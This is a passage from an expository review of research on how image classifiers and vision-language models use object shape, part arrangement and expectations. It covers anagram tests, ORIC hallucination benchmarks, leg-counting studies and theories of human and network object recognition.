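The finished image looks like a wolf, but it looks like an elephant when its squares are rearranged. Every prompt specified a painting with a simple black texture on a grey background, so colour is little help in identifying the animal. The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

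The share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly is its Configural Shape Score (CSS):

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if both labels are right and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses has a 1 in 81 chance of labeling a pair correctly, so it should get about one of the 72 pairs right.

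A stricter baseline assumes that the pieces contain enough clues to narrow the choice to wolf and elephant, but that their arrangement affects the answer only haphazardly. The model would then name each picture correctly half the time, and both pictures a quarter of the time. A score of up to about 25% is therefore weak evidence that a model uses arrangement systematically.

The researchers tested 86 trained models. The table shows six of them, with ImageNet accuracy and CSS in percent.

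| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs right, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76.4 | 23.6 | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 56 |

The two models of similar ImageNet accuracy mentioned earlier are ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, and SigLIP, which uses the same design but is trained to match images with captions. With only 72 pairs, chance could explain a difference of a few points between models, but not one of 54 points.

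The two models produced their answers somewhat differently. ViT-B/16 used a classifier layer trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the researchers took the strongest label within each animal group. SigLIP compared the picture with the animals' names. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap between their scores, because the largest EVA-CLIP model also scored 77.8% and used a classifier layer like ViT-B/16's.

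DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels or captions, also did well, but ResNet-50 scored only 16.7%. The best image models of 2025 therefore do not ignore how parts are arranged, although this had seemed to be a general property of neural networks in the 2018 and 2022 experiments.

The best models' scores approached those of people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by noise, and then chose from nine icons. People may do better with unlimited time, as they did with rotated objects, so the comparison doesn't show that models match people who look carefully. The 86 models did not include chat assistants, whose difficulties with altered animals and logos also have other causes.

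### Checking how the models solve the anagrams

Rearranging an object's parts creates new joins between them. A model could perhaps recognise an elephant from a bit of contour that crosses one of these joins, without processing the whole animal. BagNet's patches straddle the joins, so it would do well if such clues were enough, but its best version got 4 pairs right. BagNets are weaker classifiers in general, but the gap between 4 pairs and 56 is so large that joins alone probably don't explain the higher score.

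Doshi and colleagues then looked for the step at which a model combines distant parts. A vision transformer processes its patches in a series of blocks, and in each block, attention lets every patch collect information from the others. The researchers restricted attention in one block at a time. Under the "inside" rule, a patch could collect information only from neighbours within one or two patches, and under the "outside" rule, only from patches further away. The summary that determines the label could still draw on every patch.

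Applying the "inside" rule to DINOv2's middle blocks greatly reduced the score, while applying it to early or late blocks did less harm. The "outside" rule changed almost nothing. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a radius of two patches gives a window 70 pixels across, slightly wider than one 64-pixel anagram piece. DINOv2 therefore relied on information from beyond roughly one piece's width, mainly in its middle blocks.

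The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did. Its lower score partly explains this, since it had few correct pairs to lose. But the restriction also changed its internal summary of the picture less than it changed DINOv2's, and that measure doesn't depend on how many pairs a model gets right.

A further comparison works for models without attention. The researchers measured how similar a model's internal descriptions were for three kinds of picture pair:

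- a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces
- a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces
- two wolves made from different pieces

In the early layers of the largest EVA-CLIP model, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar descriptions. Just past the middle of the network, the descriptions of the two wolves began to resemble each other, and by the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar descriptions in every layer. Across all the models, CSS correlated positively with the animal's effect on the final description (0.80) and negatively with the pieces' effect (−0.70).

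The image generator determines which animals and arrangements appear in the anagrams, so the pairs may cover only some of the ways in which arrangement matters. All of the pictures also show coherent animals. The test therefore shows whether a model can distinguish a wolf from an elephant by arrangement, but not how it classifies a heap of bus parts that forms no object. A model with a high score might still classify the heap as a "school bus", because classifiers have no label for a heap.

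### Ignoring texture is not the same as using shape

Before the anagrams, researchers usually measured a model's use of shape with a number called shape bias, which comes from the cue-conflict pictures:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 such pictures. It names the shape in 20, the texture in 60 and something else in 20, so its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. After being trained to ignore texture, it still names the shape in 20 pictures, but it names the texture in only 5 and gives unrelated answers for the other 75. Its shape bias is now 20/25, or 80%, even though it recognises no more shapes than before.

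Real training methods seem to have a similar effect. Doshi and colleagues examined three that raise shape bias:

- training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicts the label
- training on adversarial examples with small pixel changes
- keeping only the most active units in each layer

All three raised shape bias substantially but improved the anagram score modestly or not at all. Across the 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

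The researchers also removed the misleading texture from the background of the cue-conflict pictures, where it normally covers both the background and the object. Shape bias rose in most of the models, by about as much as it had after training on repainted pictures. They take this as evidence that the measure depends on more than how well a model recognizes shape. That seems right, though a plain background also makes the outline easier to see, so even a perfect measure of shape recognition might rise somewhat.

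Wen, Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with the Disrupted Structure Testbench. For each ImageNet photograph, a texture-synthesis program makes two versions that keep the texture but break up the overall structure. A model passes by distinguishing the original from the altered versions. Models that did well on cue-conflict pictures did not do well on this test. Those trained on repainted pictures had learned to ignore style, but the shape information they used still came mostly from local detail. Doshi and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced a ResNet-50 trained this way and also found small fragments instead of the whole object.

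Anagram scores correlated at 0.76 with how much a model relied on the object rather than its background in ImageNet-9, while shape bias correlated at only 0.32. Models that use arrangement were also more robust to image noise. These results don't prove that sensitivity to arrangement causes the other strengths, since better training may improve all of them together. But they suggest that anagram scores are more useful than shape bias for choosing a model for unfamiliar scenes.

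### Recognition from the outline alone

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* that seems less favourable to current models. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, according to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only texture, such as fur without an outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the object's inner details but removed its usual outline.

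No network reproduced the full human pattern of successes and failures. People did better than the networks when the silhouette was the only clue. In general, networks trained on both images and text were considerably closer to people, but they lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only clue.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives the same account.

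This is compatible with the anagram results, in which the best models came close to people, because the two tests require different abilities. An anagram has paint strokes, eyes, ears and other inner detail, and the model has to work out how they fit together, whereas a silhouette has only a boundary. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially when an object appears from an unusual viewpoint. A model could be good at using those cues and poor at recognizing an object from its boundary alone.

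The available answers also affect the results. "Crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode" are all ImageNet labels, so the networks probably chose from the full list of 1,000. In the anagram test, only the labels for nine animals counted. If a network's best guess for a painted wolf were "chain mail", it could still be marked correct as long as "wolf" scored higher than the other eight animals. The anagram score therefore measures whether a model contains information about arrangement, which is easier to achieve than having that information determine its answer.

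The pictures filled with crosses have a further problem, because the pattern is strong evidence for something other than the outlined object. "Chain mail" is a poor answer for a cat made of crosses, but it does describe the pattern. The test therefore partly measures which of the two a model treats as the subject, as with a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". The plain silhouettes don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that networks are worse than people at using an outline.

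SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which were trained on images and text, did very well on anagrams, but in Kato and colleagues' study, models trained this way lost their advantage as a group when the overall shape was disrupted. The best few may have done much better than the rest, but the press accounts give no scores for individual networks. Running the same models on both sets of pictures, with the same list of permitted answers, would show whether the two findings conflict.

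Experiments with broken outlines support the conclusion that people are better than models at recognising objects from contours. In a test described in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), 50 people and more than 1,000 models had to recognise objects from disconnected fragments of outline. People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were badly broken up, while most models were near chance. The exceptions had trained on very large image collections. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, report 1,038 networks and 12 object categories, including bananas and shovels.

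### Whether convolutional networks can learn arrangement

Transformers get the highest anagram scores, which raises the question of whether convolutional networks fail because of their design or what they were trained to do. Kayyam (2026) blames the design in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that convolutional networks without feedback will always favour texture, even with more data or altered training pictures. He attributes much of the apparent disagreement between studies to differences in method, and thinks the field needs new designs that can combine information across the whole image.

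Convolutional networks learn local patterns easily because each filter covers a small area, but they can also learn how parts are arranged. Later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so a unit deep in the network can respond to wheels below windows but not to wheels above them. ResNet-50 averages over positions at the end, much as BagNet does, but by then the values at each position depend on a large part of the image. BagNet is a ResNet-like network modified so that these values depend only on a small part.

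Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) tested whether convolutional networks use the spatial arrangement of an object's features to classify it. Their feature-scrambling method changes this arrangement and measures whether classification gets worse. If a network uses only the presence of the features, scrambling them should not reduce its accuracy. The researchers also varied how much of the image the network's units could respond to.

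Researchers found that convolutional networks can use relationships between fairly distant parts of an object. How much they did so depended heavily on the training data, such as whether it consisted of textures or sketches. Sketches have little surface detail, so a network has to learn how the lines fit together. On ImageNet, the networks used different strategies for different classes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a network's design alone determines what it learns.

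However, the networks learned how parts are arranged only up to an intermediate scale, between small details and the whole object. This fits the earlier experiments, since a network that uses medium-sized parts would notice some kinds of scrambling but could miss that a bear's legs face the wrong way. Doshi and colleagues also note that studies in which networks do learn spatial relations typically use artificial images or extra training for that purpose. These studies therefore don't show what networks learn from ordinary training.

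The clearest evidence that training matters comes from two transformers, SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16, which have essentially the same design but differ by 54 points on the anagrams. No equally direct comparison exists for convolutional networks. Training a ResNet-50 on SigLIP's captioned images with the same objective, then testing it on the anagrams, would show how much of the ResNet-50's 16.7% score is due to its design.

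## How expectations mislead vision-language models

Unexpected scenes cause two opposite errors in VLMs: a model may miss an object because it is unlikely in the scene, or report an absent object because the scene suggests it. *ORIC* (Li, Ling et al., 2025) found both errors in GPT-5. In a picture of an office, the model found a computer mouse but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that wasn't there.

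Both errors fit the odds example, although a VLM's expectations can come from text as well as photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that scoring methods make these errors more likely. If a lucky guess earns credit and admitting uncertainty earns none, a model scores best by guessing whatever is likely in that scene. Li and colleagues take this idea from theoretical work on language models and don't test it in their experiments.

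### How ORIC chooses its questions

Every question in ORIC asks whether a named object is in a COCO photograph. Half of the questions are about objects that are present but surprising. To find these, the program works as follows:

1. For each kind of object in the photograph, measure the total area that its boxes cover.
2. Treat the kinds that cover the most area as background, and the smaller half as candidates.
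3. Give GPT-5 the names of the background objects, without the picture, and ask whether a candidate is likely to be there too.
4. Keep the candidates for which GPT-5 answers "no", and choose among them at random.

The other half are about objects that are absent but plausible:

1. Use CLIP to find the photograph that looks most like the one in question.
2. For each object $O$ that is missing from the original photograph, use CLIP to score how well the phrase "an image contains $O$" fits the similar photograph.
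3. Keep the objects with the highest scores.

The score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the phrase, multiplied by 100. In one example, the three highest-scoring objects were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found six faulty ones. They judged 82 of the 150 objects present in the images to be strongly out of place and 65 to be borderline. Many ORIC questions therefore involve objects that are much less out of place than a train in an office.

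### Results on 50 questions and on 2,000

For a pilot study, the researchers took 25 "yes" and 25 "no" questions from POPE, an older benchmark of the same kind. They changed the object in each question but kept the photograph and the correct answer. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle, which was also in the image. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", and neither was in the image.

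They scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", which is usually close to accuracy when the two answers are equally common. All four models scored 96 or more on the original questions and about 60 on the changed ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, fell from 98.0 to 58.3. It answered 49 of the 50 original questions correctly but only 30 of the changed ones, where guessing would get about 25 right.

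The two sets of questions were not evenly matched, however. The researchers picked the new objects by hand, and the original questions were unusually easy, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 88.0 on POPE as a whole. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may also be harder to see than a bat for reasons unrelated to the scene, so using identical photographs doesn't rule out visual difficulty as a cause of the drop, although Li and colleagues argue that it does. A model that reports a sheep may also have mistaken the cow for one.

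The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. The researchers tested 18 VLMs, averaging each one's results over four wordings of the questions, and two object detectors that accept any object name. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest macro F1, at 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. On POPE they scored 88.0 and 88.6, so they scored 8 to 10 points lower on the surprising questions, a much smaller drop than the 40 points in the pilot. GPT-5 may have been at a slight disadvantage because the present objects in the questions were ones that GPT-5 itself had not expected.

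Models differ greatly in the kind of error they make, which overall scores don't show. GLM-4v-9B missed 62% of the present objects and reported 8% of the absent ones as present, whereas Molmo-7B missed 7% and reported 46%. Part of this difference is probably that some models have a stronger bias toward answering "yes", much as a detector with a lower confidence threshold reports more objects.

### Separating surprise from size

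To measure the effect of each selection method, the researchers compared it with choosing objects at random. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Model | Missed, random objects | Missed, surprising objects | Reported, random absent objects | Reported, plausible absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.5 | 28.1 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1 | 31.2 | 2.2 | 18.3 |
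| Emu3 | 32.8 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 4.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 47.0 |

Every model had more trouble finding surprising objects than randomly selected ones. But the program chose the surprising objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, and the random selection apparently had no such limit. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of size.

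Li and colleagues also report results by object size, which help to separate the two. Qwen3-VL-8B found 80% of small objects in POPE and 70% in ORIC. For medium objects the figures were 90% and 78%, and for large ones 96% and 85%. The other three models in this comparison also did worse on ORIC at every size.

Small objects make up 44.8% of ORIC and 27.6% of POPE, while large ones make up 14.0% and 37.4%. If Qwen3-VL-8B had kept its POPE success rate at each size but faced ORIC's mix of sizes, it would have found about 86% of the present objects, compared with 89% on POPE. It actually found about 75% on ORIC. By this rough estimate, the mix of sizes explains about 3 points of the model's 14-point drop from POPE to ORIC, and 3 points of GPT-5's 16-point drop.

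The remaining 11 to 13 points are an upper estimate of the effect of surprise. The size classes are broad, so ORIC's objects could still be smaller than POPE's within each class. They may also be half-hidden more often, or appear once where a POPE object appears several times. Drawing present objects at random from the smaller half, without GPT-5's filter, would give a cleaner comparison, but the study didn't do this.

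The results for absent objects are easier to interpret, because object size can't affect them. All four VLMs falsely reported absent objects at least four times as often when the questions named plausible ones. In some cases the model may have confused two similar objects, like the cow and the sheep, and in others it could have correctly reported an object that COCO's labellers overlooked. But the hand check found only three faulty questions among 150 about absent objects, so labelling mistakes can't explain most of the increase.

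The researchers also sorted the errors that persisted across all four wordings. About half involved an expectation from the general scene, fewer involved two objects that usually go together, and the fewest involved a nearly complete set with one member missing. The researchers conclude that scenes challenge the models most. However, about half of the questions in the hand-checked sample were also of the scene type, so the models may have made more of these errors because they got more of these questions.

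### Training on surprising scenes

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions from photographs outside the benchmark. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, each with some reasoning and a final "yes" or "no". A response earned one point for the right answer and one for the required format. The training program then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

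$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight responses have the right format but only five have the right answer, those five get about +0.8 each and the other three about −1.3, so training favours whatever led to the correct answers. If all eight score the same, every value is zero and the question provides no training signal.

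Training raised the model's macro F1 on ORIC from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from absent objects, which the model falsely reported 10% of the time, down from 15%. It still missed 24% of the objects that were present, down from 25%. This training would therefore do little to help the model notice an object it had missed, such as an overturned bus.

The model's score also rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on 200 questions from AMBER, a more general test of hallucination, though a 3-point gain on so few questions could be chance. On 200 questions from HallusionBench, which uses illusions and figures, its score stayed at about 69 to 70. The researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the benefits may come from extra practice at yes-or-no questions rather than from surprising scenes specifically.

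### Counting the legs of a five-legged animal

When a model says there is no train in a picture of a train in an office, it may have failed to detect the train, or its expectations may have outweighed the visual evidence. Pictures that contradict common knowledge can help distinguish these two causes. In 2023, Nitzan Bitton-Guetta and colleagues introduced WHOOPS!, an early benchmark of synthetic images that break common sense. Some later benchmarks put the misleading expectation in the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows the opposite, so a wrong answer could be due to the wording.

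In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions about altered pictures, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For an ordinary puma, a model will answer "four" whether it counts the legs or relies on memory. For a puma with an extra leg, a model that counts correctly should answer "five", while one that relies on memory will still answer "four". A model that counts badly should sometimes answer "three" or "six". The wrong answers therefore help show whether a model miscounted or relied on memory.

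The researchers used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. In another test, they drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell.

Five leading VLMs of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) identified and counted everything correctly in 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.1% accuracy and gave the expected answer 75.7% of the time. The table shows the averages in percent.

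| Subject | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The illusion questions had only two possible answers and included unaltered versions, so 50.9% is no better than guessing. On average, the models got 78% of the original illusions right and 24% of the altered ones. The grids were new, so the models' expectations in that test came from the surrounding cells, not from memory.

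Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which averaged 30.7% accuracy. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animal legs only 4.8% of the time. Its overall improvement is therefore weak evidence that it would notice an unexpected part on a familiar animal.

People also relied on expectations when they had little time to look. In an online test with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, accuracy rose to 94%, so the extra legs were clearly visible. Results were similar for rotated objects.

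However, giving the usual number doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture. A model that can't count the lines on a Go board might reasonably guess 19, just as "boat" was a reasonable guess for a vague shape by the sea. A fairer test would use parts that are few and easy to count.

### Smaller counts and newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, with 554 pairs of realistic pictures. The second picture in each pair changes the number of one part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers of parts are small. Each question offers four answers, including the usual number and the altered one.

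In a counting test, 16 VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors more evenly. The two most recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on altered pictures than the best open models. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B.

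This average is much higher than the 17.1% that Vo and colleagues reported, but the difference doesn't show that VLMs improved between the two studies. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and five heads on a giraffe are easier to notice than a fifth leg on a puma. The results for people aren't directly comparable either. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but each of their answers was the majority vote of 25 viewers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

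Difficulty with counting still causes some of the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two parts to 20% when there were seven or more. The models also gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time), which leaves only a gap to detect, than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%).

### Instructions, longer reasoning and tools

Telling a model to look carefully helps only slightly. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. In the earlier study, asking a model to ignore prior knowledge added 1.9 points, and asking it to check its answer added 2.7.

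Vo and colleagues got a larger gain when they showed GPT-4.1 correctly labelled pictures of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. But three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, so a model could score about 75% by always answering "five". The gain is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 counted more carefully.

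Longer reasoning has had modest effects too. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned on reasoning in four open models, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average. In ORIC, asking the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step lowered its score by about a point. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as a model's reasoning got longer, then fell. Models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that extra reasoning did harm. A model may also not reason at all when an answer seems obvious. The reasoning model o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

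GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 had reasoning switched off in the CounterCount tests, so their scores don't show how well they do with it on. The small gains that open models got from reasoning are only a rough guide to how much it would help these two.

Models also need to know when to use tools for zooming and cropping. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could use code to examine pictures. Average accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1% with tools, and the model used them on just 29.7% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.6%, but part of the difference may be due to which questions it chose. Even with tools, it scored only 8.3% on animals, where zooming in on a leg doesn't help if the model doesn't count the legs.

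Models that mark each item they count did much better. Moondream-2B, a very small model, has a counting mode that locates each item and gives the number of locations as its answer. It scored 74.4% on the altered animals, while the five leading models averaged 2.1%. Molmo-72B can also point to items, and it scored 90.1% on the animal questions where it did so. These results are strong evidence that the legs are detectable and that requiring a model to locate each one can largely overcome the expectation. The method worked less well on other images, and Moondream-2B scored only 16.9% on logos and 1.8% on game boards.

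### Whether the model sees the extra leg

A VLM's image encoder might fail to detect the extra leg, or the language model might fail to use that information. Vo and colleagues looked for the information inside LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open VLM, by training a linear classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the VLM's internal activations. The probe was correct 95.3% of the time on the image encoder's output and 89.1% on the last layer of the language model. The full VLM scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal.

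The researchers conclude that the language model overrides correct visual information with what it has memorised. This may be right, but the image generator produced the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of counting legs. On abstract pictures of four or five rectangles, where neither number is expected, the probe scored 99.4% and the VLM 65.5%. This VLM therefore has trouble using visual information even when no memorised fact contradicts it, so memorised facts can't be the whole explanation.

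In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have got the expectation from recognising the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, perhaps because an unblurred leg or feather can still reveal the subject. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds of their pictures, the expected answer became 40.6 points less common, but accuracy rose by only 21.1 points. About half of the expected answers that disappeared became other wrong answers, so the models often miscounted even without the expectation.

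Alzahrani and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave 35.2% more attention to the parts in question when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. Attention to the parts may lead to correct answers, or clearer parts may simply attract more attention and also be easier to count.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers increased the attention directly. Attention weights come from a softmax, so adding $\log\alpha$ to the score $z_j$ of an image patch multiplies its weight relative to the other patches by $\alpha$:

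$$\tilde z_j=z_j+\log\alpha\quad\text{for patches that show the counted parts}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3 in the 5% to 10% of attention heads that already focused most on those parts. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the picture from these heads. Accuracy across the 14 open models rose by 3.3 points on average. The intervention adds no visual information, so the models must already have had some evidence that they weren't using. But the gain was small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model and specified where it should attend. The experiment therefore traces some of the errors, but not most of them, to too little attention to the right place.

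## What the errors show about learned representations

A network's representation of an image is the numbers it computes from the pixels and uses to choose an answer. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers try to infer what a network has learned about buses or cows from its mistakes. Four accounts could explain the mistakes described so far. More than one could be true of the same network, but they lead to different predictions.

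| Account | What the model does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Uses any cue that predicted the label in training | Changing the cue changes the label, even if the object is intact |
| Stored views | Matches images to familiar appearances, without recovering 3D structure | Accuracy on a new view depends on how much it looks like a familiar one |
| Feature tally | Adds up local details with little regard to arrangement | Rearranging an object's parts leaves the label unchanged |
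| Single pass | Processes the image once and never checks | A second look corrects many of the errors |

### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat training as a search for a decision rule, meaning any way of getting from an image to a label. Some rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on new images of the same kind, but fail when conditions change. The rule people intended the network to learn should work in all these cases.

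Researchers trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore get every training picture right by using shape, the number of white pixels or location, and nothing in the pictures showed that shape was the intended cue. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

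The network's design and training objective also affect which shortcut it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using location in this example. They add that the usual training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple cue that works.

Background experiments fit the shortcut account well, because a classifier that still outputs an object's label after researchers have erased the object must be using something else in the picture.

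The shortcut account explains rotation failures less well. Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects on a plain background, so the surrounding scene could not have caused these errors. The shortcut could have been in the object itself, such as a row of windows above a row of wheels, but if any feature can count as a shortcut, the account can explain every failure after the fact. Researchers can test the account by naming the cue in advance and changing only that cue. For example, researchers predicted that adding a baseball to an image of a grey whale would make a network label the whale "great white shark".

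### Parts and views in human vision

The stored-views account comes from an older dispute about how people recognise objects. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people divide an object at its deep concavities into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called these volumes geons and thought 36 kinds or fewer would be enough. People can identify geons from simple edge properties that look the same from most angles, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

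In this theory, the brain stores an object as a structural description, which lists its geons and how they fit together. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle on its side, while a bucket is a cylinder with a curved handle on top. People who can make out two or three geons should recognise the object quickly, even from a new angle.

In the 1990s, Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff defended a view-based theory, in which people store several views of an object and compare new images with them. If so, recognition should become slower and less accurate the further an object is turned from the nearest stored view. The structural theory predicts that turning the object will have little effect as long as the same geons stay visible.

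People take longer to name objects that have turned further from upright, which favours the stored-view theory. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the structural theory also requires the relations between parts to be detectable in every view from which a person would recognise the object. But a saucepan's handle can be hidden when it points directly away from the viewer. The two theories may partly describe different tasks, though. Biederman later argued that people prefer to use geons and rely on a secondary process for objects that geons can't distinguish, such as two similar cars.

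### Which new views a network recognises

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, ran a similar test on neural networks. In each experiment, they trained a network from scratch to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation during training. The others appeared only in a narrow range, for example with the nose pointing down. The researchers then tested the network on these objects in the orientations in which it hadn't seen them.

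ResNet-18 did much better on some new orientations than on others. It could recognise objects after a slight turn, or after a turn within the plane of the picture, like a photograph rotated on a table. It also recognised views with outlines similar to those seen in training, such as an aeroplane from behind when training had shown it only from the front. A formula based on these three kinds of similarity predicted how accuracy varied across orientations, with a correlation above 0.8 in all the main experiments.

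These results fit the stored-views account, since the network did best on new views that looked like familiar ones. But the more objects it had seen from every side, the better it also recognised those it had seen from only some angles, mainly when they were rotated within the picture plane. It had apparently learned from the fully seen objects how rotation changes an image, and applied this to the others. This worked even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were abstract block shapes.

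The experiment is a weaker test of Biederman's theory because the network had to tell individual aeroplanes apart, and two airliners can have the same geons in the same arrangement. A network that represented only rough parts would struggle with this task from any angle, but could still recognise both airliners as aeroplanes.

### New combinations of object and viewpoint

Networks may fail on unusual views because their training data lack them, or because their design prevents them from applying what they have learned about one object to another. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, investigated both explanations. (The final version appeared in 2022. Madan also led the camera-search experiments described earlier.)

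The images can be arranged in a grid with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. The researchers set aside one cell in every row and column for testing, and trained networks on some of the other cells. A network might see a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, then be tested on the Thunderbird from the side. Its training images included every car and every viewpoint, but not the Thunderbird from the side.

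The researchers varied the number of category-viewpoint combinations in the training set but kept the total number of images constant, so more combinations meant fewer images of each. The main datasets were rendered street scenes with five car models at five angles, photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle at six angles, and handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes. Each network had to identify both the category and the viewpoint, and its score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on categories and 40% on viewpoints would score 60%.

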